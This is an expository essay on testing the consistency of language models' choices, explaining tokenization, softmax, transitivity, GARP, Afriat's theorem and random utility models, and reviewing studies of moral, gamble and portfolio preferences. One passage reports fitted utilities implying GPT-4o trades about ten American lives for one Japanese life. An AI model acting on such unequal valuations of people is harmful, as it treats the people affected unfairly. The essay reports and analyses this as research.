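# What consistency tests of language models show: structure in the outputs or a decision process inside

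## How a language model makes a choice, and two kinds of claim about it

Large language models are programs that continue text. Researchers now study some of those continuations as choices, using methods that economists and psychologists first developed to study people. In a typical exchange from *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show a model two one-sentence situations, both of which people might think morally wrong, and instruct it to reply with only the number of the worse one. Situation 1 might describe a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike, and situation 2 a woman spraying graffiti on courthouse steps. Suppose the model outputs "1".

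A researcher learns little from one such answer, but with a few dozen can check whether they fit together, for instance whether they rank the situations from worst to mildest. When they do, some researchers conclude that the model weighs moral values against each other, and others conclude only that its answers form an orderly pattern. They disagree about what can be inferred from the answers about the process that produced them, so it helps to begin with how the model gets from the question to the "1".

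### From the prompt to the answer

The network works on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are strings of characters that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and swaps each for a number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. For each token the model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers fixed during training. This vector is the first version of the token's hidden state, which the rest of the network keeps updating. Researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream, because each layer of the network adds something to it and does not replace it. In the notation of van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, the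 update is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. (The formula leaves out that the layer also draws on the hidden states of earlier tokens.)

Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward network. The attention heads carry information from one token to another. For the current token, a head scores the relevance of each token up to that point, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the tokens' contents in those proportions. A layer runs several heads in parallel, so one can track grammar while another links pronouns to names. The feed-forward network then reworks each token's vector separately. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the effect with the word "bat". Its vector may start out with features of both animals and sports, then lose the animal features if "baseball"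 came earlier in the text. In the moral question, the layers can bring information about both situations to the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its reply.

At that position the model multiplies the final hidden state by a large matrix and obtains a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

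Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer picks. If "1" has a logit of 2, "2" has a logit of 1 and every other token has negligible probability, then "1" has a probability of 73% at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that probability to 88%, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 62%. A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield "1" one time and "2" the next.

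Wasson and colleagues stop the procedure just before the draw. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to 1. This gives a choice probability from a single query, whereas an experimenter with human subjects would have to repeat the question many times. They also present every pair of situations in both orders, in case the order affects the answer.

At temperature 1, this choice probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, since $p_1/p_2 = e^{z_1 - z_2}$. This difference does not necessarily measure how much worse the model rates situation 1 than situation 2. The layers could produce the same difference by computing a severity for each situation and comparing the two, or by raising the score of "1" for some reason unrelated to severity.

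### When the model writes a reasoning trace first

Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of the trace goes through the whole path above, and the sampler's pick joins the input for the next token. By the time the model produces its "1", it is therefore responding to the question plus several hundred or several thousand tokens of its own text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, put the contrast this way: without a trace, the computation is a deterministic pass through the network, whereas a reasoning model draws one trajectory from a distribution of possible ones. The probability of an answer is then an average over traces $t$:

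$$P(\text{"1"}) = \sum_t P(t)\,P(\text{"1"} \mid t)$$

Suppose 70% of a model's traces focus on the harm to the student and lead to "1" with probability 0.95, while the other 30% focus on the damage to the courthouse and lead to "1" with probability 0.2. The overall probability of "1" is about 0.73, almost the same as in the example without a trace, but most of the randomness now comes from which trace the model writes.

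When a model reasons before answering, a tester can no longer read the choice probability off one pass and has to sample many traces instead. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off for this reason. A trace also makes the process somewhat easier to study, because it has intermediate points. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that cuts a trace at selected places, samples new continuations from each, and records how the distribution of final answers shifts as the text grows. The trace's faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects what produced the answer, is a separate question.

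### A cycle, and what a consistency test checks

A third situation from the same materials is a US ambassador who jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are. Suppose the model picks the unfair grade as worse than the graffiti, the graffiti as worse than the joke, and the joke as worse than the unfair grade. A person could defend any one of these answers, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking contains all three. If $u$ is a number for how wrong each situation is, then $u$(grade) > $u$(graffiti) > $u$(joke) > $u$(grade), and $u$(grade) would have to be larger than itself. The answers violate transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

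Three situations make three pairs and so eight possible patterns of answers. Six of the eight match a ranking and two are cycles, so answers chosen by coin flip would pass this test three times out of four. Testers therefore use more options. Wasson and colleagues use seven, which make 21 pairs, and only about one in 400 of the possible patterns matches a ranking.

The standard argument that cyclic preferences are a defect is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022) illustrates it in *Money-Pump Arguments* with an academic in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. Contract B is an associate professorship at 5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at 6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A because the pay is so much better. A dean who knows this charges the academic 20 dollars to exchange A for C, another 20 to exchange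 C for B, and another 20 to exchange B for A. The academic agrees to every trade and ends up with contract A again, 60 dollars poorer.

As Gustafsson points out, this version only works on someone who does not look ahead. An academic who knew the full series of offers would stop at C. But the dean can reorder the offers. The dean first offers to let the academic keep A for a small fee and end the matter. If the academic refuses, the dean offers a free exchange of A for B, and if the academic refuses again, a free exchange of A for C. Reasoning backwards, the academic would accept C at the last step, so the second step is a choice between B and C, and the academic would choose B. The first step is then a choice between B and A minus the fee. Since the academic prefers A to B by at least some small amount, the academic pays the fee to keep A, even though refusing every offer would have kept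 it for free.

A model isn't trading money when it labels situations "1" and "2", so a researcher would have to test separately whether a model with cyclic answers would also accept the dean's trades. But the same form of check applies to the model's answers. A structural consistency test checks whether a set of choices jointly obeys a stated rule, such as transitivity. It does not measure whether the choices are right. A model that put graffiti above murder would pass a transitivity test if the rest of its answers fitted the same order. Because a model's choices are probabilities, the tester also has to decide when a probability counts as a choice, for instance whenever it exceeds one half.

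Four families of test recur in this literature:

- Transitivity tests look for cycles in choices between pairs, as Wasson and colleagues do.
- Budget-choice tests vary the trade-offs on offer, much as changing prices do for a shopper, and check the picks against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which roughly forbids contradicting in one menu a preference shown in another; Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applies this to survey questions about ethics.
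- Fitted-utility studies look for numbers that reproduce a model's choices as closely as possible, as Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, do for choices between states of the world such as receiving a pet parrot.
- Belief-action tests compare what a model states with what it does: Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask for the probability that a patient has a disease, ask for a decision about the patient in a separate context, and check whether one near-rational agent could have produced both.

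A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the chosen option has the higher number. Representation theorems state which patterns of choice guarantee that such a function exists.

### Two claims about the same answers

Suppose a model passes, with all its choices among the seven situations fitting one order. "Its choices fit a ranking" is an output claim. It describes the pattern in the answers, and anyone with the list of answers can check it. "It chose by consulting a ranking" is a process claim. It describes the causal steps inside the model that led to those answers. The model could have given exactly the same answers even if this claim were false. For each family of tests, there is one claim of each kind.

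| Data | Output claim | Process claim |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between pairs | The choices admit a ranking | The model consulted a ranking |
| Choices from budget menus | Some utility function explains the picks | The model scored the options and took the best |
| Choices with fitted utilities | The fitted numbers predict the choices | The model compares options by a stored value |
| Stated probabilities and decisions | One near-rational agent could have produced both | One internal estimate drives both |

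An as-if representation is a utility function that reproduces a model's choices, whether or not the model computes anything like it. The entries in the middle column require only an as-if representation.

Engineers can write down every multiplication a language model performs between the prompt and the answer, but the process by which it chooses is still open to doubt. Keller and Eisenmann explain this gap with a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. For language models, the machinery and the sequence of matrix operations are known. But the operations use billions of automatically tuned numbers and are not labelled "estimate the harm" or "compare". The interesting process claims are about the procedure in Marr's sense, and some are stronger than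 others. The claim that some quantity tied to each situation affects the answer is much weaker than the claim that the model keeps a complete ranking and looks things up in it.

Researchers differ in how carefully they separate the two kinds of claim. Seror writes that models act "as if guided by an underlying utility function" and adds that the method is agnostic about where the coherence comes from. Yamin and colleagues ask only whether a model is "observationally equivalent" to a near-rational agent, and Wasson and colleagues call transitive structure necessary but not sufficient for attributing moral competence. Mazeika and colleagues go further, concluding from the coherence of a model's choices that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", which most readers will take as a claim about what is inside the model. They also look for utility representations within the network,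 which is a different kind of evidence from a good fit to the choices and has to be judged separately.

The distinction has practical consequences. Yamin and colleagues describe a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat bothering the patient as something to avoid, and a developer would fix the two faults differently. Smolin and Wilder (2026) note in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that evaluators face a similar problem with deception, because whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes.

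Output claims support some predictions. Smolin and Wilder treat a model's belief as a single hidden number, estimate it from the replies to some prompts, and use it to predict the replies to others, without examining the model's internals. These predictions depend on the new prompts resembling the old ones. A process claim, if true, also gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue and some idea of where it will break down.

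We can't infer from a ranking of seven situations where an eighth would fall, or whether the enlarged set would still be free of cycles. But if the model works out a severity for each situation separately and then compares them, the eighth has a severity too, and a few comparisons should be enough to place it among the other seven. The same issue arises with other tasks, such as screening complaints against employees. The ranking should show up there if the model uses the same severities in both tasks, but it might not if the ranking comes from steps that only operate when the prompt offers two numbered options.

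Retraining shows the difference between the two claims most clearly. Smolin and Wilder mention the hope that developers could shape the mechanisms behind behaviour directly, instead of supervising only outputs, which requires knowing what the mechanisms are. Suppose a model ranks the unfair grade as worst, then the graffiti, then the ambassador's joke, and its developers train it to pick the joke as worse than the unfair grade. If the model still compares one value per situation, at least one other answer must change, because either the joke now ranks as worse than the graffiti or the graffiti now ranks as worse than the unfair grade. If the model instead handles each pair separately, training can change that one answer without changing the other two, which produces the cycle described earlier.

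## What the mathematics behind a passed test establishes

The theorems behind consistency tests share a form: a set of choices obeys a certain rule if and only if some utility function reproduces the choices. The simplest one covers a finite set of options, such as the seven moral situations. Write $x \succeq y$ if a model judges situation $x$ at least as bad as situation $y$. The judgments are complete if the model gives one for every pair, ties included. They are both complete and transitive (the earlier rule, with $\succeq$ in place of "beats") if and only if there is a function $u$ with

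$$x \succeq y \iff u(x) \ge u(y)$$

Half of the proof is immediate, because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so judgments that follow it are too. For the other half, a tester can list the situations that $x$ is at least as bad as, including $x$ itself, and let $u(x)$ be the length of that list. If $x \succeq y$, then by transitivity everything on $y$'s list is also on $x$'s, so $u(x) \geq u(y)$. If the model judges $y$ strictly worse, then $y$'s list contains $y$ and everything on $x$'s list, which does not include $y$, so $u(y) > u(x)$. If the unfair grade is judged worse than the graffiti, and the graffiti worse than the ambassador's joke, the values of $u$ are 3, 2 and 1. Wasson and colleagues use essentially the same count to read a ranking off a model's answers.

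Only the order of these numbers matters. The values 100, 2 and −7 would reproduce the same judgments, so a tester can't conclude that the model rates the grade as *much* worse than the graffiti. As Mazeika and colleagues note, a set of preferences determines a utility function only up to monotonic transformation, meaning any change to the numbers that preserves their order.

### Choices from budgets

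Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, covers a chooser who buys quantities of goods under a budget. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) sets it out as follows. Each observation consists of a list of prices and the bundle the chooser bought. If the chooser bought $x$ when $y$ cost no more, economists call $x$ "revealed preferred" to $y$, and if $y$ cost strictly less, "strictly revealed preferred". The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles that include a strict preference, so if a chain of revealed preferences leads from $x$ to $y$, then $y$ must not be strictly revealed preferred to $x$.

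Suppose a model has 6 to spend on rice and beans. When rice costs 1 per unit and beans cost 2, it buys 1 unit of rice and 2.5 of beans, written (1, 2.5). When the prices are swapped, it buys (2.5, 1). Each bundle costs 6 at the prices where the model chose it but would have cost only 4.5 at the other prices, so each choice reveals a strict preference that the other contradicts. No utility function on which more is better can reproduce both choices. If (2.5, 1) were at least as good as (1, 2.5), the model could have bought it at the first prices, spent the remaining 1.5 on more of both foods, and had something better than what it took. The same argument at the second prices rules out the opposite ranking.

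Now suppose the model picks (4, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle costs 6 in the menu where the model picked it and 9 in the other. The other bundle was therefore unaffordable each time, so the picks reveal no preference between the two and GARP holds. By Afriat's theorem, GARP holds if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function assigns each pick a value at least as high as that of every other bundle affordable in that menu.

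The proof constructs such a function from the data. For each observation $t$, with prices $p_t$ and bundle $x_t$, the tester looks for a number $u_t$ and a positive multiplier $\lambda_t$ that satisfy

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t) \quad \text{for all } s, t$$

and then sets $U(x) = \min_t\,[u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t)]$. For the two picks above, $u_t = 0$ and $\lambda_t = 1$ work. Leaving out a constant, the result for $r$ units of rice and $b$ of beans is $U = \min(r + 2b,\ 2r + b)$. It rates both picks at 6 and rates nothing affordable in either menu higher.

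The function $\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{b}$ fits the same picks. It gives each pick a value of 3 and everything else in that pick's menu a lower value. But the two functions differ on bundles that neither menu offered: the first puts (2.1, 2.1) above (4, 1), and the second puts it below. A simple rule of thumb, spending two thirds of the budget on the cheaper food, would also produce both picks without rating any bundle. The test is also easy to pass with so little data. A model that picked at random along the two budget lines would violate GARP only one time in nine.

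Some condition on the utility function is needed because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant function makes all bundles equally good and so rationalizes any purchases. Requiring that more is better rules out constant functions. (For ethical survey questions, where the highest answer need not be the best, Seror relies on a version of the theorem adapted to surveys.) If a finite set of choices from budgets like these fits a utility function under which every bundle has a slightly better one nearby, it also fits one that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing. So a tester who fits a concave function to a model's purchases hasn't shown that the model values extra units less and less.

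In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using such theorems to evaluate and train language models. Andrews notes that because the theorems are "if and only if" statements, once a set of choices passes, no further test of the same choices can show that the model fails to maximize a utility function. But further analysis of those choices also can't show whether the process inside the model maximizes a utility function or the model only behaves as if it did.

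### Scoring a near miss

GARP is pass or fail, so testers often report Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, they count a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the chooser spent, and find the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. In the failing example, each rejected bundle cost 4.5 when the chooser spent 6, so the index is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

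According to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), an index of 0.8 means, roughly, that there is some utility function for which the chooser could not have bought something as good as each pick for less than 80% of what that pick cost. Economists often read the index less carefully, as the share of income that the chooser used well, with the rest wasted. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste presupposes some level of well-being that the chooser could have reached for less money, and no utility function makes all of the choices optimal. In Echenique's two-menu example, the index is 0.8, which would imply 20% waste, but buying each bundle at the other's prices would have saved 35%.

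The index is also a poor measure of how often choices conflict. In Echenique's hypothetical example, Alice follows one set of preferences in nine periods out of ten and Bob switches between two sets every period, yet both score 0.8.

Andrews notes that choices can score 1 on the index and still violate GARP if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Suppose a model takes (2, 2) at prices (1, 2), spending 6, and (4, 1) at prices (2, 1), spending 9. The bundle (4, 1) would also have cost 6 in the first menu, and (2, 2) would have cost only 6 in the second. These choices violate GARP, but shrinking the first budget by any amount removes the contradiction, so the index is 1. Testers can avoid such ties by drawing prices at random from a continuous range. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), an early application of the index to a language model, treats 1 as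 a perfect pass. The paper also warns of the opposite error, in which a chooser with an ordinary utility function violates GARP because a menu offers only certain discrete bundles.

### When the choices are probabilities

Both theorems treat each choice as settled, whereas a language model assigns a probability to each option. Write $P_{xy}$ for the probability that it chooses $x$ over $y$. Researchers have compared language models with four models of consistent probabilistic choice:

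- The weak utility model requires a single ranking such that, in every pair, the chooser picks the higher-ranked option with probability at least 0.5.
- The high certainty model requires the same with probability at least 0.9.
- The random utility model allows many rankings. The chooser draws one at random for each question and answers according to it, so $P_{xy}$ is the total probability of the rankings that put $x$ above $y$.
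- The Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues fit, gives each option a normally distributed utility with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of the others. The option with the higher draw wins.

Let $d = \mu_x - \mu_y$ be the gap between the two means, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the gap between the two draws, so that $s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal cumulative distribution, the Thurstonian choice probability is

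$$P_{xy} = \Phi(d/s)$$

The random utility model implies a triangle inequality. Any ranking with $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ also has $x$ above $z$, and the rankings with both of those features have a total probability of at least $P_{xy} + P_{yz} - 1$. Therefore

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

If the probabilities for up to five options satisfy the triangle inequality for every triple, some mixture of rankings fits them. Wasson and colleagues use seven situations, for which that condition is not enough, so they check directly whether a mixture of rankings can reproduce the probabilities.

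Two of their examples show that the weak and random utility models are independent. Suppose $P_{xy} = 1$, $P_{yz} = 1$ and $P_{xz} = 0.5$. The ranking $xyz$ predicts every choice at least half the time, so the weak utility model holds. But 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the random utility model fails: if every ranking in the mixture puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, then $x$ has to beat $z$ every time. (The exact tie isn't important, and 0.51 would give the same verdicts.)

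Now suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The majority choices form a cycle, with $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$, so the weak utility model fails. Yet a chooser can produce these probabilities by drawing a ranking at random for each answer, with probability 0.4 for $xyz$ and 0.2 each for $yzx$, $zxy$ and $zyx$. Each answer then comes from a transitive ranking, although no single ranking describes all the answers.

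| $P_{xy},\ P_{yz},\ P_{xz}$ | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5 | holds | fails | fails |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | fails | fails | holds |
| 1, 1, 0.9 | holds | holds | fails |
| 0.76, 0.76, 0.92 | holds | fails | holds |

The last row shows what the Thurstonian model predicts for utilities with means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 1. Any choices that fit this model perfectly also satisfy the weak utility model, because the option with the higher mean is chosen more than half the time, and the random utility model, because every draw of utilities ranks the options.

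In practice, the Thurstonian fit is never perfect. The fitting program returns means and variances for any data, even cyclic data, so the evidence is how well those numbers predict the choices. Their units are also arbitrary, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every probability unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and pool the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear exactly indifferent between all the options.

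Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested whether ten Llama models' choices between gambles fit the weak and random utility models. They ask which class of choice functions describes the output well, and state that they do not aim to uncover a "cognitive process".

### Existence and computation

All of these results establish that a suitable utility function, or a distribution over rankings, exists, but not that the chooser computes one. A passed test by itself therefore provides only an as-if representation of the choices. In the finite case the tester builds $u$ by counting, and in the budget case from prices and purchases. Neither construction uses any information about the chooser except the list of choices, so two systems that make the same choices get the same functions, whatever happens inside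 them.

The existence of a utility function is informative only because one function has to cover many choices. If the function may change with every prompt, any behaviour fits, because each prompt's function can assign 1 to the option the model picked and 0 to every other option. Such functions fit even the cycle among the grade, the graffiti and the joke, the contradictory purchases of rice and beans, and answers chosen by coin flip. Echenique likewise observes that any consumer's purchases fit preferences that are unstable enough.

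A tester therefore has to decide beforehand which prompts should share a utility function. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and requiring consistency only within that role, since a model might reasonably choose differently as a retiree's adviser and as a grocery shopper. But different wordings of the same problem should share a function, so a contradiction between them counts as a violation. Both decisions are sensible, but they reflect what the tester wants from the model and don't follow from any theorem.

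Even one stable function can be consistent with different beliefs and utilities. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) models choices under uncertainty with a softmax over expected utilities and a parameter for how closely the choices track them. It does not attribute any particular internal computation to the chooser. In simulations, Helzner recovered the tracking parameter well, but beliefs and utilities were much harder to estimate from uncertain choices because a change in one can offset a change in the other. In the simplest case, a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 0.8 give the same product, 0.4, as a probability of 0.8 and a utility of 0.5.

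### Reading logits as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, argue that language models are easier to inspect than people, because a researcher can read their utilities directly. They offer a model two investment portfolios, labelled A and B, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and require a one-token answer. They then prove that softmax sampling is exactly a random utility model. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, sampling from the softmax gives the same probabilities as computing

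$$U_i = z_i + T\varepsilon_i$$

for every token, with independent shocks $\varepsilon_i$ from a standard Gumbel distribution, and picking the token with the highest $U_i$.

The proof is short for two tokens. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, so the model picks A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/T})$, which is the softmax formula. The logits 2 and 1 from the earlier example again give 73% at temperature 1. An economist studying people has to infer utilities from choices and assume a distribution for the noise. With an open model, a researcher can record $z_A$ and $z_B$, which is why Buchanan and Foster call the model's decision-making apparatus "directly observable".

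The proof is correct, but the only fact it uses about language models is the softmax at the end. It applies equally to an image classifier that gives "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 1, and to a program that picks its logits at random. The noise is an as-if description too, since a sampler can pick a token with a single random number, without adding a shock to any score. The "utility" belongs to a token within one prompt, so it can change with every prompt. Buchanan and Foster accept this consequence. They write that the ranking within one prompt is transitive "by construction", and that the empirical question is whether separate prompts share one stable ordering.

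They examine this question with six diagnostics on 12 models, all of which answered without reasoning first. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

| Diagnostic | What it checks | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Probability falls on the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | A and B get equal probability when both label the same portfolio | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk gets the higher probability | 1.000 for all |
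| Transitivity | Choices from separate pairs form no cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | On the way from a worse portfolio to a better one, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models respond sensibly to return and risk, which is evidence that they are consistent across prompts. But the reflexivity scores are a problem for treating a logit as a portfolio's utility. Half of the models score below 0.01, so when both labels describe the same portfolio, the less favoured label gets under 0.5% of the probability on average. The lowest independence score, 0.122, means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, whereas a fixed utility for each portfolio plus independent Gumbel noise would leave them unchanged. The proposition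 about softmax holds for all 12 models whatever their scores, so it can't justify treating logits as utilities for any of them.

Buchanan and Foster first remove the effect of position from the comparisons between different portfolios. Suppose the logit gap in favour of "A" is 9 when A labels the safer portfolio and 5 when A labels the riskier one. They take half the difference, 2, as the strength of preference for the safer portfolio. But this model would output "A" more than 99% of the time in both cases, so it would almost always choose the riskier portfolio when that came first. They report that position affects the final choice only between identical or nearly identical portfolios, so such reversals should be uncommon in their data.

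They also fit the corrected gaps with a simple formula for the utility of a portfolio,

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\beta$ the degree of risk aversion. Their estimates of $\beta$ run from about 0.003 to 0.011. Take a portfolio with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 15%, and another with 10% and 30%. At the low end of that range the riskier one has the higher utility, 7.0 against 5.2. At the high end it has the lower one, −1.0 against 3.1. For the open-weight models, the formula accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the gaps.

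This is a strong claim about outputs, based on measured scores instead of counted choices. It does not establish whether any layer computes $V$ for each portfolio and compares the two values. In a further experiment, Buchanan and Foster retrained a small Llama model towards $\beta = 0.0001$ and, separately, $\beta = 0.0045$. On portfolio pairs not used in training, they estimated $\beta$ at 0.000087 and 0.00456. The training penalized differences between the model's logit gaps and those given by the formula. The result therefore shows that developers can train this pattern into the final scores and detect it there with the estimator.

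Logits give a tester much better data than sampled answers. A single run yields exact choice probabilities, so checking the 0.5 threshold or the triangle inequality takes only arithmetic. Song and colleagues sampled 20 answers for each pair of gambles in a given format. With 20 answers, the standard error of a probability near one half is about 0.11, too large to tell 0.6 from 0.5, so they had to use statistical model comparison and count some results as inconclusive. Logits also let a tester see a preference weaken when the answer stays the same. A logit gap of 10 gives a choice probability of 99.995% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, which would look identical in a small sample.

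Some test results nevertheless depend on the temperature. Suppose the logit gaps are 2 for $x$ over $y$, 2 for $y$ over $z$ and 0.5 for $x$ over $z$. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.62, which violate the triangle inequality. At temperature 4 they are 0.62, 0.62 and 0.53, which satisfy it. Temperature is set outside the network, so the same network fails the random utility test at one setting and passes it at another. Temperature doesn't affect the test of the weak utility model, which depends only on which option in each pair has the higher logit.

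Buchanan and Foster limit their claim to one-token answers, which they describe as the model's preference before it reasons. If the model writes a reasoning trace first, a logit gap from one run gives the choice probability only for that trace. Reasoning may also change the answers. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the four axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice between gambles, and found that models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering.

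## What the tests have found, and what a failure rules out

Some published tests find almost no inconsistency in language models, and others find it in most of the choices they examine. The studies use different tests as well as different models. Some tests require consistency across five options and others across hundreds. Some average the answers before looking for a ranking, and some count a deviation of a fraction of a percentage point as a failure.

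### Gambles and states of the world

Song and colleagues found few violations of transitivity in the ten Llama models they tested. They used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people, with choices such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5 or an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. They wrote each pair in six formats, which varied how the prize was written and whether the chance was a fraction or a percentage. They tested every combination of model, gamble set and format against both the weak utility model and the random utility model, making 600 comparisons. They counted a violation when the answers were more than about three times as probable under a model that didn't require transitivity as under the utility model being tested. They found violations in 11 comparisons, all involving versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven involving Llama 3 8B Instruct.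 Song and colleagues conclude that the models generally satisfy transitivity, and suggest that fine-tuning may have made the answers more variable.

The low number of violations is weaker evidence than it appears, because the analysis pooled the two orders of each pair. Pooling makes a language model that always picks the first option look indifferent, and the random utility model allows indifference. The versions without fine-tuning consistently fitted the random utility model best, as they would if position affected their answers more than the gambles did. The pooled results can't show whether position explains the fit.

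Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on a much more varied list of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The list makes almost 125,000 pairs, so they asked about a selection, favouring pairs with similar fitted utilities and outcomes they had seldom compared. They used each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a measure of capability. Models with higher scores gave more decisive answers, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. Their answers also contained fewer cycles. In the largest models, a random triple had less than a 1% chance of forming a cycle, compared with 25% for answers chosen by coin flip.

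Other patterns strengthened with capability. The utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, came closer to the average utility of its prizes. Asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities also imply disturbing trade-offs, such as roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life in GPT-4o's choices. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the comparisons on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with other option labels and phrasings, and in the middle of long programming logs. They report high correlations between the resulting utilities.

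Mazeika and colleagues write that the choices of larger models increasingly resemble those of "an agent with a well-defined utility function". That is an output claim, and these results support it as an approximation. They do not establish an exact ranking of all 500 outcomes, which form more than 20 million triples, so even a cycle rate of 0.1% would leave about 20,000 cycles. A list this varied also contains many easy comparisons, whereas in people, violations of transitivity concentrate among options of nearly equal value, as Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. Favouring close pairs partly makes up for this. Mazeika and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that models possess value systems which guide their decisions. That is a process claim, for which they also rely on probes of the network's hidden states.

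### Moral choices

Seror ran an early test of moral consistency in October 2024, on 39 models that newer ones have since replaced. The models rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5, for instance that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm. After one free round, each model went through 160 rounds in which it had to pick one of 100 ready-made sets of five ratings. All the sets in a round satisfied a constraint such as

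$$2q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 + q_5 = 12$$

which makes agreement with the first statement twice as expensive as agreement with any other. Other rounds moved the high price to a different statement or measured some of the ratings down from 5 instead of up from 0.

None of the models satisfied GARP. The highest efficiency index was 0.417, on a scale where 1 means no contradictions apart from ties. Seror therefore compared each model's index with those of 1,000 simulated data sets, in which a program picked at random from the same menus. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the simulations scored as high as it did. Seven models passed, with indices between 0.333 and 0.417. Passing means that a model's picks contradict each other less than random picks usually would, not that a utility function reproduces them.

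The score needed to pass also depends on the menus. An index of 0.333 was enough for Llama 3.2 1B to pass, but not for GPT-4o, because random picks from GPT-4o's menus did at least as well 30% of the time. Seven of the 39 models passed, compared with about two expected if all of them had picked at random. But five models did worse than random picks usually do, with more than 96% of the simulated random picks from their menus scoring at least as high.

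The low indices don't show that the models lack stable preferences either. The constraint above has 521 solutions, and each menu showed only 100 of them, so a model with perfectly consistent preferences would have found its favourite missing about four times out of five. Taking the next best option can produce contradictions in the model's choices. Seror gives this as a reason for not using a strict pass-or-fail test.

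Seror asks whether language models have a "moral mind" and compares what they share to "moral DNA", but takes no position on the source of the coherence and warns that it may be "surface-level mimicry". The evidence fits that warning better. Seror fitted utility functions to the seven models that passed and found that their ideal ratings all lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to neutral. But ratings picked at random from such menus would also average somewhere between 2.1 and 2.9.

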